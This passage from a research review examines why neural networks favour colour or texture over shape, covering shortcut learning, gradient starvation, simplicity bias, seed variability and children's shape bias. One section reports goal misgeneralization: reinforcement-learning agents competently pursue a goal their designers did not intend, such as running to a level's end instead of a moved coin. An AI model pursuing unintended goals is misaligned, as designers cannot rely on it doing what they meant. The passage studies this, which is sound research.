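Hermann and colleagues probed networks already trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50, like AlexNet, contained much more shape information than its answers reflected. A probe on ResNet-50's last convolutional layer identified the shape of stylized images with 66.2% accuracy and the texture with 80.9%, while the network's own answers matched the shape on 15.7% of the images and the texture on 44.9%. Shape became harder to decode after ResNet-50 averaged its feature maps over all positions, and also through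 AlexNet's fully connected layers. They concluded that the final layers remove shape information.

The comparison between the two probes probably favours shape. For each test, the researchers held back one of the ten shape photographs and one of the three texture pictures in every category, then tested the probes on all the images made with either. About three quarters of these test images used a shape photograph that also appeared in the training images with another texture, while only about one in six used a texture picture that appeared in training. The shape probe could therefore often succeed by matching the outline of an individual object from the training images, such as one particular cat. This could explain why the shape probe scored higher than the texture probe on AlexNet, but probably not why it scored so far above chance.

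Islam and colleagues used a stricter test of shape, in which the read-out had to mark the object's pixels rather than name the object. They froze a ResNet-50 and trained three small convolutional layers on its last activations. A second version also had to give each pixel the right class. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a percentage of the area covered by either one, averaged over the classes.

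| ResNet-50 weights | Marking the object | Marking it with the right class |
|---|---|---|
| Random, frozen | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained for this task | 82.2 | 68.1 |

The row for random weights shows how much of the score needs no training. ImageNet training then raised the score most of the way to that of a network trained for the task, although ImageNet labels don't include object locations. After 10 of the 90 epochs, the score for marking the object was 77.1, against 79.4 at the end. Islam and colleagues describe this as 97% of the final score, but an untrained network already scores 58, so the first ten epochs brought about nine tenths of the gain.

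These scores come from ordinary photographs, in which texture also helps to separate an object from its background. On stylized photographs, the ImageNet network scored only 45.7 for marking the object and 8.5 with classes. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet scored 60.3 and 26.4. So the ImageNet network encodes a good deal about where objects are, but much of that information seems to depend on ordinary texture.

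A cue can be readable from a network's activations without playing a part in the task at hand. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* reports that probes trained on natural images to separate objects from backgrounds did much worse when only symmetry, parallel edges or outward-curving outlines marked the object. New probes trained directly on those cues read them much better from the same activations.

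### Learning order and strength of encoding

Decodability shows whether a probe can find a cue, but not how much of a layer's activity the cue accounts for. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) measures that amount as the share of the layer's variation that can be predicted from the cue alone. In a network trained on one easy and one hard fact about a string of digits, the easy fact accounted for over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%. Before training, a probe could already read the easy fact with at least 98% accuracy.

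Learning order explains part of this gap. Training the network on the hard fact first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another part arises because a network can compute a hard fact in several ways. For example, it can compute whether exactly one of two digits is 1 through different intermediate steps, and a mixture of these steps spreads the information over many dimensions.

The link between how easily a network learns a cue and how strongly it represents that cue is weaker in vision. Plain CNNs and ResNets trained to name all three cues both learned colour first and shape last. Colour accounted for the most variation in the later layers of the plain CNNs, but shape did in the ResNets. When the researchers added two more objects to each picture, colour and texture overtook shape in the ResNets too.

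To test whether encoding strength affects which cue a classifier uses, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of networks that had learned several facts about strings of digits. The new label depended equally on an easy fact and a hard one. The classifiers used the two about equally when both were only weakly related to the label, but relied much more on the easy one when both were highly predictive. The original networks had computed both facts almost perfectly with a linear output layer, so a probe could have read either one from the same activations, and decodability alone would not have predicted this preference.

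## Why can an easy cue beat a more reliable one?

In Hermann and Lampinen's digit experiment, a network favoured an easy cue that was right 80% of the time over a hard one that was right 90% of the time. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues studied such choices in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) by varying two properties of a cue separately. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. They call the more available but less predictive cue the shortcut and the other one the core cue.

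### Two hidden numbers

Each training example starts with a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core cue. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The best guess from one number alone is its sign, so the predictivity of cue i is

ρ_i = Pr(label = sign of z_i) = ½ × (1 + erf(μ_i ÷ √2))

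where erf is a standard function for areas under the bell curve. A μ of 1.036 gives a predictivity of 85%, and a μ of 1.282 gives 90%.

The network receives a list of 100 inputs instead of the hidden numbers:

x = α_s × z_s × w_s + α_c × z_c × w_c

Each w is a random direction of length 1, and each α sets how much its cue is amplified. Amplifying a cue doesn't change its predictivity, just as a person's height is equally informative in metres and centimetres. The researchers also varied availability by nesting, or passing a cue through layers of a random network to make it harder to recover.

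Even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut. In the main experiments, the two numbers had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. With predictivities of 85% and 90%, the ideal classifier gives the core cue about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. The researchers therefore tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers and scored its reliance from −1 (core cue only) to +1 (shortcut only). Then

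shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

### Amplification, depth and nonlinearity

The standard network had eight layers and trained on 3,200 examples. When both cues were 90% predictive, it favoured the amplified one. With enough amplification, it favoured this shortcut even when the other cue was more predictive.

Amplification matters because a training step changes each weight in proportion to the size of its input, and the new weight then multiplies that same input. If a cue has ten times the amplitude, its effect on the output therefore grows about a hundred times as fast at first. A linear network, whose layers compute only weighted sums, can eventually reach the ideal weights, and the linear networks in the experiments were relatively unbiased. Adding one hidden layer with a ReLU or a similar nonlinear function produced a clear bias.

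Making the network deeper increased the bias further when the shortcut had a predictivity of 85% and 64 times the core cue's amplification. Networks also preferred the less deeply nested cue when both cues had equal amplification.

### Larger objects and backgrounds

The researchers then made images of a circle and a square, using the shortcut number to set the circle's colour and the core number to set the square's. They amplified a cue by enlarging its shape so that it covered more pixels. An 18-layer ResNet relied more on the circle's colour as the circle grew. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network favoured the circle's colour even though it predicted the label less well than the square's.

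Both cues here are colours, so the experiment does not test colour against shape. But its result fits Tartaglini and colleagues' finding that networks classify by texture less often when the texture no longer covers the background.

The researchers ran a more natural test with Waterbirds, a collection of images in which land birds and waterbirds are pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird's type matched the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell sharply, much more than an optimal classifier's would. They found a similar pattern with celebrity photographs, where a smile influenced whether a network labelled a face attractive.

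The comparison with an optimal classifier may be too strict. The bird's type predicts the label with 99% accuracy only if the classifier can identify the bird, which a network trained from scratch on 1,200 pictures often cannot do. For such a network, relying on the background may be the best available strategy.

Changing the pictures gave more direct evidence. Networks classified more of the mismatched birds correctly when the birds were larger, or when the researchers removed parts of the background, turned it grey, blurred it or added noise. Greyscale and blur both helped, so the networks had apparently been using the background's colour and fine detail. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 responded to these changes too, even though only its new final layer had been trained on the birds.

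### The kernel argument

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for a network with one very wide hidden layer. Its weights hardly change during training, so the network's predictions depend on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the neural tangent kernel. A new input gets a label like those of the training inputs it most resembles.

A kernel measures the similarity of two inputs. For a linear network, it is their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries). For a ReLU network, it is the product of their lengths and a curved function of the angle between them. The kernel and the data determine a few patterns, or eigenfunctions, from which the network builds its predictions. The linear network has one pattern, a weighted sum of an input's entries. The ReLU network has that pattern and another, which takes the same value for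 an input and its negative.

Next, the researchers rescale one cue slightly and calculate how well the new predictions align with the old ones, ignoring their overall size. In a linear network, this only makes the single pattern stronger or weaker, so the alignment stays the same whichever cue they rescale. Linear networks therefore have no availability bias. In a ReLU network, rescaling changes the balance between the two patterns, and the alignment responds differently to the two cues. The direction of the bias is the sign of

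(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) × (a₁ − a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the amplifications. A positive result means a bias towards the more available cue, and a negative one means a bias towards the less available cue. Either way, the network favours the cue with the larger product of a and μ.

Suppose cue 1 has a predictivity of 85% and cue 2 has 90%, so μ₁ is 1.036 and μ₂ is 1.282. Let a₂ be 1.

| a₁ | a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂² | a₁ − a₂ | Sign of the product | Favoured cue |
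|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.77 | −0.1 | + | Cue 2 |
| 1.2 | −0.10 | +0.2 | − | Cue 2 |
| 1.3 | +0.17 | +0.3 | + | Cue 1 |

The switch comes at 1.282 ÷ 1.036, or about 1.24. Beyond that, the formula favours the less reliable cue.

### What the proof assumes

The proof needs several simplifications:

- The network has two fully connected layers and is wide enough for its kernel to stay fixed.
- It learns by minimising squared error.
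- The two cues enter the input in perpendicular directions.
- The examples in each class barely vary, so the class averages can stand in for them.
- A quadratic formula, 815/3072 × (1 + u)², replaces the true ReLU function of the angle, where u is the angle's cosine.

Simulations tested the last two, using 50 training examples, a little real variation and the true ReLU kernel. The direction of the bias followed the same trend.

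The proof assumes that examples hardly vary, which limits the worked example. Under that assumption, both cues predict the label almost perfectly, and μ measures the distance between the classes rather than reliability. The worked example gets its threshold of 1.24 by applying the formula to noisy cues, which the proof does not cover. The experiments did use noisy cues, but the amplification ratios at which they found a clear bias, such as 64, are far above 1.24.

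The theorem also gives only the direction of the bias. If two cues are equally strong and one becomes 10% weaker, alignment changes by roughly one part in ten trillion according to the theory's formulas, so the large biases in the experiments need further explanation.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to the assumption of small variation because real images in a group differ widely. They analyse linear networks trained on clusters of examples, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. If the cluster averages are perpendicular, the network's weight for cluster k has the size

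weight = π_k × m_k ÷ (v + π_k × m_k²)

Here π_k is the cluster's share of the examples, m_k is the distance of its average from zero, and v is the average variance. Suppose two clusters hold 90% and 10% of the examples and both distances are 1. With a variance of 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 0.999 and 0.990. With a variance of 0.1, they are 0.90 and 0.50, so the common pattern gets much more weight even in a linear network.

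These weights minimise squared error, so they are consistent with the finding that linear networks are unbiased. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues measure bias as departure from the optimum, and Lim and colleagues show that the optimum itself can favour the common pattern.

Lim and colleagues also propose a measure of availability for real pictures, based on how closely a labelling matches the patterns that the kernel learns fastest. The availability of a white patch beside handwritten digits rose when they enlarged it from one pixel to seven by seven. On Waterbirds, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true ones, but the researchers had chosen those labels by inspecting the network's answers, so some agreement was likely.

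### Gradient starvation

Another explanation is about what happens after a network learns its first cue. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way common features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a theory of networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

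With two classes, let m be the network's score in favour of the correct class. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the error signal from that example has the size

error signal = 1 ÷ (1 + e^m)

At the start, m is about 0 and the signal is 0.5. If the network learns colour and m rises to 5, the signal falls to 0.007, about 75 times weaker. Even if shape predicts the label just as well, little error remains to learn it from.

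Pezeshki and colleagues prove that, for two features whose learning is slightly coupled, strengthening the stronger one lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. This proof also assumes a fixed kernel. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the proof concerns the end of training and does not show gradients shrinking during training. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues note that the proof's notion of strength mixes predictivity with availability. Their networks, trained on squared error, still showed a shortcut bias, so the bias does not require cross-entropy.

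The theory suggests a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs so that the network never becomes too confident from one cue. Pezeshki and colleagues tested it on coloured handwritten digits that a network had to classify as below or above five. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 23.7%, and the penalty raised it to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. Both coloured-digit networks still followed colour when the digit was missing, so the penalty had made the network use shape as well as colour.

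The researchers chose the penalty's settings using the test images, which makes the gain look larger than a user could expect. A quarter of the labels were also deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, and colour was the better guide in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show an easy cue beating a more reliable one. Lim and colleagues show that a very strong penalty gives a linear network the same decision boundary as squared error, and that boundary can still favour the shortcut.

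### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, attribute a network's choice of cue to the simplicity of the rule each cue requires. They measure simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that cue allows. One piece is enough if one class has low values and the other has high ones, but the boundary needs four if the classes alternate in five bands, or "slabs".

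In one experiment, each example had 50 cues, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One was a single-cut cue, where a single threshold separates the classes. The other 49 were five-slab cues, where the classes alternate across five bands of values. Networks used only the single-cut cue, and scrambling the other 49 had no effect. Without the single-cut cue, the same networks learned the five-slab cues and reached 100% accuracy.

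Shah and colleagues then made the single-cut cue correct only 95% of the time, alongside seven-slab cues that were always correct. Six fully connected networks still relied entirely on the simpler cue and reached about 95% accuracy on new examples. Their training accuracy was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they apparently memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning the slabs.

A proof for a simplified version shows why the network learns the simple cue first. In the three-slab cue, one class lies at 0 and the other at −1 or +1. The positive and negative values cancel, so the first training steps push that cue's weights in no consistent direction. When a single cut separates the classes, every example pushes the cue's weights in the same direction.

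Counting straight pieces measures simplicity exactly for slabs but is hard to apply to photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such studies relied on partly artificial images because they lacked a general definition of a feature. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), researchers use several non-equivalent definitions of simplicity. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes availability, too, as much harder to define mathematically than predictivity. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) brings simplicity and availability closer by linking a cue's simplicity to how strongly it varies along its main direction. Amplifying the cue would increase that variation.

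### A head start, then starvation

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) combine the simplicity and starvation explanations in a proof about a two-layer ReLU network. The network receives a long string of values, each +1 or −1. The true label depends on whether the first two values differ. The third value is a shortcut that matches the label except in a fraction λ of the examples.

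At first, the network's reliance on both cues grows at a similar rate, but the shortcut starts far ahead. Once the network classifies most examples confidently by the shortcut, the error signal shrinks and the network almost stops learning the true rule. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network gets nearly every ordinary example right and nearly every exception wrong, even with enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

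With more exceptions, the network can learn the true rule despite the shortcut. In simulations with strings of 100 values, the shortcut still dominated when λ was 10%. With larger fractions, the shortcut's weights grew and then shrank, and some units began to learn the true rule around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, though it kept the shortcut in separate units. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove this recovery only for an idealised single unit.

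Shah and colleagues saw no such recovery when 5% of examples were exceptions. That may be too few, but their networks also trained repeatedly on a fixed set of examples and could memorise the exceptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar use fresh examples at every step, so exceptions keep producing errors until the network learns the rule. Marty and colleagues likewise found that a network needs less data to switch from colour to digit shape when colour is less reliable.

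A cue's availability, and so the size of its head start, may depend on the training algorithm as well as the image. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent, which learns the strongest components of the data first, with an idealised version of the Muon algorithm, which learns all components at the same speed. However, the result concerns only deep linear networks.

### What the explanations predict for shape, texture and colour

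| Explanation | Which cue should win | What should help shape |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The cue with the best combination of reliability and strength in the input | Making texture fainter or smaller |
| Gradient starvation | The cue learned first, if it leaves few errors | Images that texture gets wrong, or a penalty on confident outputs |
| Simplicity bias | The cue with the simplest boundary | Removing the simpler cue or making its rule more complex |

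All three explanations can account for why networks rely on solid colours over outlines. Colour fills the object, networks learn it early, and a simple rule can detect it. The diagonal experiments therefore cannot be used to distinguish between them.

Amplifying a cue makes it more available but not simpler by Shah and colleagues' definition, because its boundary still needs the same number of cuts. Simplicity in this sense therefore cannot explain why networks favoured the amplified cue. Park and colleagues' frozen classifiers likewise followed a perfectly reliable texture more often when it was drawn more strongly. But nesting had an effect even when amplification was equal, so strength is not the whole explanation.

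The size of a cue's footprint cannot explain why networks relied on a single pixel rather than the object in the experiments of Malhotra and colleagues. Simplicity is a better explanation, since a network can detect a nearly fixed pixel with a very simple rule. But the pixel also predicted the label more reliably than the object did, so the result does not rule out a role for availability.

Shah and colleagues class colour and texture as simple and shape as complex, so their account predicts that texture should win over shape. Park and colleagues' fully trained networks fit this prediction, but Hermann and Lampinen's do not, because shape was easier to decode than texture after training on both. The availability account allows either order, depending on how the experimenter draws the cues. However, it cannot predict the order before a network is trained, because nobody has a way to calculate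 how much an outline is amplified.

The most distinctive prediction of gradient starvation is that a cue that is always right should suppress the others much more than one that is usually right. Park and colleagues' frozen classifiers behaved this way, but so would a classifier that combined the two cues optimally.

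## Do reinforcement-learning agents pursue a goal by its colour or its shape?

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that chooses actions, such as moves in a maze. Its training makes actions that led to a reward more likely. Goal misgeneralization occurs when such an agent still acts competently in a new environment but pursues a goal its designer did not intend.

An agent can learn to pursue either of two goals if both earn the same reward during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. During training, the coin and the end of the level had both predicted the reward, as colour and shape both predict the label when each shape has its own colour. Placing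 the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that it also helps to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible one.

### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues also set colour against shape. They trained an agent with a convolutional network to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. This is goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, but training had not ruled out collecting yellow things.

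The behaviour was consistent across several random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so it determines the network's initial weights and other random choices in training.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, this erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When an object remained visible, it had at most four coloured pixels. An agent with no colour preference might go to whichever object is visible and pick at random when both or neither are. If the two objects disappear independently, that agent would still choose the gem 65% of the time. Missing lines could explain part of the 89%, but probably not all of it.

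### One thousand agents in a smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version in which both objects stay visible. Each maze is a five-by-five grid without dead ends, so an agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. The objects have pure colours, and reaching either one ends the episode. Training takes about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

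The researchers first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which also determined the training mazes. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. Trained agents take about four steps to reach a goal and randomly moving ones take 96, so the number of steps shows whether an agent is still competent.

An agent heading for one object may step on the other by accident. To measure how often, the researchers paired the yellow line with an invisible object, which the agent stepped on about 20% of the time. They therefore treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

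Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. A general preference for colour over shape cannot explain this change, because neither the red line nor the green one is yellow.

The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose starts from how a computer stores pictures. An agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light, and yellow is red plus green. On a black background, the objects appear in these channels:

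| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the green channel cannot detect a red line, and one that uses the red channel cannot detect a green line. In both cases, the agent goes to the gem. According to the researchers, the agents that chose the green line were using the green channel. But the gem is just as bright as the green line in that channel, so the channel alone would not produce a preference. These agents must also have responded to something else, such as the line's shape or the gem's red component.

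The first 100 agents had trained on textured backgrounds, which can make some colour channels more useful than others. When the researchers trained another 100 on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

The researchers had each of these agents choose between a red line and a green line to infer which channel it used. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. The more an agent favoured the green line over the red line, the more it favoured the yellow gem over the red line. In a regression, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. So an agent's apparent preference for colour over shape depends considerably on which of two equally good channels it happened to learn from.

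The colour channels do not fully explain the agents' preferences. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned the shape as well as a colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on black, where only the red channel carries any signal. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, but about half chose the gem, which they could not explain.

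### Rare outliers

The researchers then trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour channels, so agents can learn the task in more ways. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects.

Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines appeared in a single channel, and a third was highly capable in every test and had no colour preference. A search through this many results will turn up some oddities by chance, and the researchers dismiss one slight inconsistency as a statistical artefact. Chance is unlikely to explain a strong preference, however, because they tested every pair in 1,000 mazes.

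### Twelve goals and two stages of training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how agents generalise after learning one goal or two in succession. Each goal had one of three colours (red, blue or black) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, ring or diamond). They trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for three million steps, in a new eight-by-eight maze each episode. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another three million steps, one on each red or black goal, which gave 96 two-stage agents. For a later analysis, they added 190 agents whose training included unrewarded objects.

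The tests added one colour and two shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced every pair in 100 mazes. Its choices mostly fitted a single ranking of the objects. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour, but the balance depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence, probably because the maze walls were black too.

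Earlier goals also affected what agents pursued after later training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still pursued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued red more, and crosses much less, than one trained only on red crosses. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation.

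### Predicting an agent's choices from its training

The researchers' model, called latent policy gradients, predicts these choices without simulating the agent's network. It gives each colour and shape a value and adds the two to get an object's value v. If an object is alone in the maze, the predicted chance that the agent reaches it is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−v))

In the model, training adjusts the values to increase

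p + τ × h(p)

Here h(p) measures the uncertainty of the outcome and is highest at p = ½. The constant τ weights this term, which keeps v from growing without limit. Training stops changing the values when v reaches 1/τ.

The goal's colour and shape share the increase according to their learning strengths. Brown and Young estimated these strengths from the agents' choices: 8.9 for a cross, 6.1 for a plus or ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for a diamond and 1.6 for black. Other constants let training on one feature change the value of another.

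The table applies their formula and estimated constants to three training histories. Values are fractions of the final goal value 1/τ and start at zero.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

After training on red diamonds, a red cross already has a value of 0.56 − 0.14 = 0.42. The second stage adds only the missing 0.58, so the cross ends at 0.25 instead of 0.67. The diamond keeps nearly all its value because the second stage hardly affects it. The fitted model starts slightly below zero, which changes the amounts but not these two effects.

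The model used 57 constants shared by all 298 agents and predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. Its accuracy was 79.0% when the researchers adjusted for episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version fitted only to single-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents much better than chance. A version without the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order explains little of the overall variation.

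Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. Patterns that hold across many goals probably don't depend on the seed, but the contrast between the red-cross and red-diamond agents could change with a different one.

### Does the network or the training favour shape?

Brown and Young attribute the stronger influence of shape to the inductive bias of CNNs. They cite *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which found that ImageNet-trained CNNs match objects by shape more than by colour. But those networks learned from photographs in which shape may have been the better predictor of the label.

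Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) base this objection on an experiment in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*. Their agent, which also used a CNN, received a word and earned a reward for bumping into the right object in a simulated room. The invented word "dax", for example, always meant a black pencil. In the test, the agent had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork.

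Agents that had also learned eight shape words and eight colour words chose by colour. Agents chose clearly by shape only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour is easier to learn because it is directly present in the input, whereas the network has to compute shape. They attribute ImageNet networks' preference for shape to the many ImageNet categories that depend on shape.

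CNN agents have therefore favoured colour in some tasks and shape in others, which is hard to explain by a fixed architectural bias. Object size may matter. In the largest of the original mazes, an object covered a few pixels at most, too few to show much shape, while Brown and Young gave each maze cell 16 by 16 pixels. But shapes were also visible in the simplified maze of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, where most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

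### Differences between seeds

A training task is underspecified if it accepts several solutions that behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), 50 ResNet-50s that differed only in their seeds had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, their accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found a similar contrast in speech recognition, where error rates across six seeds differed by up to 0.04 points on familiar kinds of recordings and up to 8.57 points on another collection.

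Networks with similar accuracy can also prefer different cues. Ritter and colleagues trained 15 copies of Inception, a CNN, with different seeds. For each test object, they checked whether the network's activations were closer to those for an object of the same shape or one of the same colour. On average, the networks matched by shape in 62.8% of 50 trials, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. That deviation amounts to two or three trials, and all 15 networks leaned towards shape, although the researchers call the variability strong. A network's shape preference was almost uncorrelated with its accuracy.

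Some classifiers are even more consistent. Scimeca and colleagues found a preference for colour that held across ten seeds. But ten runs can easily miss exceptions. If one run in four followed another cue, all ten would still prefer colour about 6% of the time, and an outlier that occurs once in 500 runs would appear in a set of ten only 2% of the time.

Agreement between seeds also depends on the test. Most of the first 100 maze agents seemed to have learned the same rule when tested with a red line and a yellow gem, but tests with a green line showed that they had not. A claim that a network prefers one cue therefore needs tests with several seeds and more than one kind of conflict between cues.

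The random seed probably matters most when two cues are about equally easy to learn. A yellow line on black is equally bright in the red and green channels, so small random differences in training can determine which channel an agent uses. In the diagonal experiments, colour was far easier to learn than shape, which would explain why changing the seed did not change the networks' preference.

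## How do people choose between shape, texture and colour?

Landau, Smith and Jones ran the first experiment on this question with invented words in 1988. According to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*, the experimenter showed a child a small U-shaped object of blue wood and said "This is a dax." The child then saw seven other objects. Some had the same shape but were larger or smaller, some were cloth or sponge instead of wood, and some matched the dax in size and texture but had a different shape. The experimenter either held up one object and asked whether it was a dax, or held up two and asked which one was.

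According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults all applied an object's name to other objects of the same shape, whatever their texture or size. Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias. It was stronger in older children than in younger ones, and strongest in adults.

In *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues review three decades of later work and concede that the experiment's sample was too small and its statistical power too low by today's standards. But many laboratories have since found the same tendency in children from about the age of two.

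### Vocabulary and the shape bias

The number of words a child says predicts the shape bias better than the child's age does. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) describe a study in which Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith tested eight toddlers every three weeks. A toddler's choices shifted more towards shape between sessions when the toddler had added more nouns, with an average correlation of 0.75.

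Eight children is a small sample, and a correlation cannot show which change causes the other. The second study, by Smith and colleagues, was an experiment in which 17-month-olds played for seven weeks with objects that had four invented names. Objects with the same name had the same shape but differed in colour and material. By the end, the children extended new names to objects of the same shape, while a control group did not. According to *Beyond modeling abstractions*, the trained children's vocabularies also grew much faster than the control group's. So learning names for same-shaped things can produce a shape bias, which seems to help children learn more names.

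The kinds of nouns a child knows also matter. Most early nouns, such as "ball" and "chair", name solid things with a typical shape. Kucker and colleagues report that children who know unusually many names for solids defined by their material, such as "chalk" and "ice", are less likely to choose by shape. Children who start talking late show a weak shape bias or none, and some prefer texture.

### When the preference weakens

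Children do not apply the shape bias to every new word. English-speaking children who hear a non-solid substance called "some dax" extend the word by material, but if they hear the same substance called "a dax", they extend it by shape. *Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992) summarises evidence that by the age of three, children extend a new adjective by colour or texture.

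Many of the first non-solids that children learn to name are foods, which they usually encounter at mealtimes. Sixteen-month-olds in a highchair handled non-solids more messily than those at an ordinary table, and chose by material more often.

Texture also matters more when an object looks alive. If an unfamiliar object has eyes or shoes, English-speaking three-year-olds tend to extend its name only to things that match it in both shape and texture. Japanese-speaking children do this by age two, perhaps because Japanese uses different verbs for the presence of living and non-living things. VGG-19 showed a loosely similar divide between animals and man-made objects on Baker and colleagues' filled silhouettes.

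Small changes in procedure can also alter the result. Children who had to choose between two deformable objects chose by shape, but similar children who were asked about one object at a time accepted matches in either shape or material. A forced choice can therefore hide that a child finds both answers acceptable, and the same may be true for an adult who has to pick one category for a stylized image.

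Seeing more than one example can make texture easier to use. *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format*, a 2025 study of preschoolers, builds on evidence that children who compare several examples of a new word can apply it to other objects with a less noticeable similarity, such as texture, when shape is irrelevant.

### Word statistics or beliefs about kinds?

Psychologists disagree about why naming an object directs children to its shape. On the attentional-learning account, children hear many nouns that each refer to things of the same shape, and this association makes them attend to shape whenever they hear a new noun. On the shape-as-cue account, children believe that a noun refers to a kind of thing, and they use shape because it is good evidence of kind.

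The early experiments seemed to support the first account, because children preferred shape when they heard a name but not when the experimenter asked which object "goes with" another. Diesendruck and Bloom (2003), in *How Specific Is the Shape Bias?*, objected that asking what "goes with" an object isn't asking about kinds. They showed children an object and three others, one matching it only in shape, one only in colour and one only in material, and varied the question. The table gives the average number of times children chose the shape match in four trials.

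| Question | Three-year-olds | Two-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
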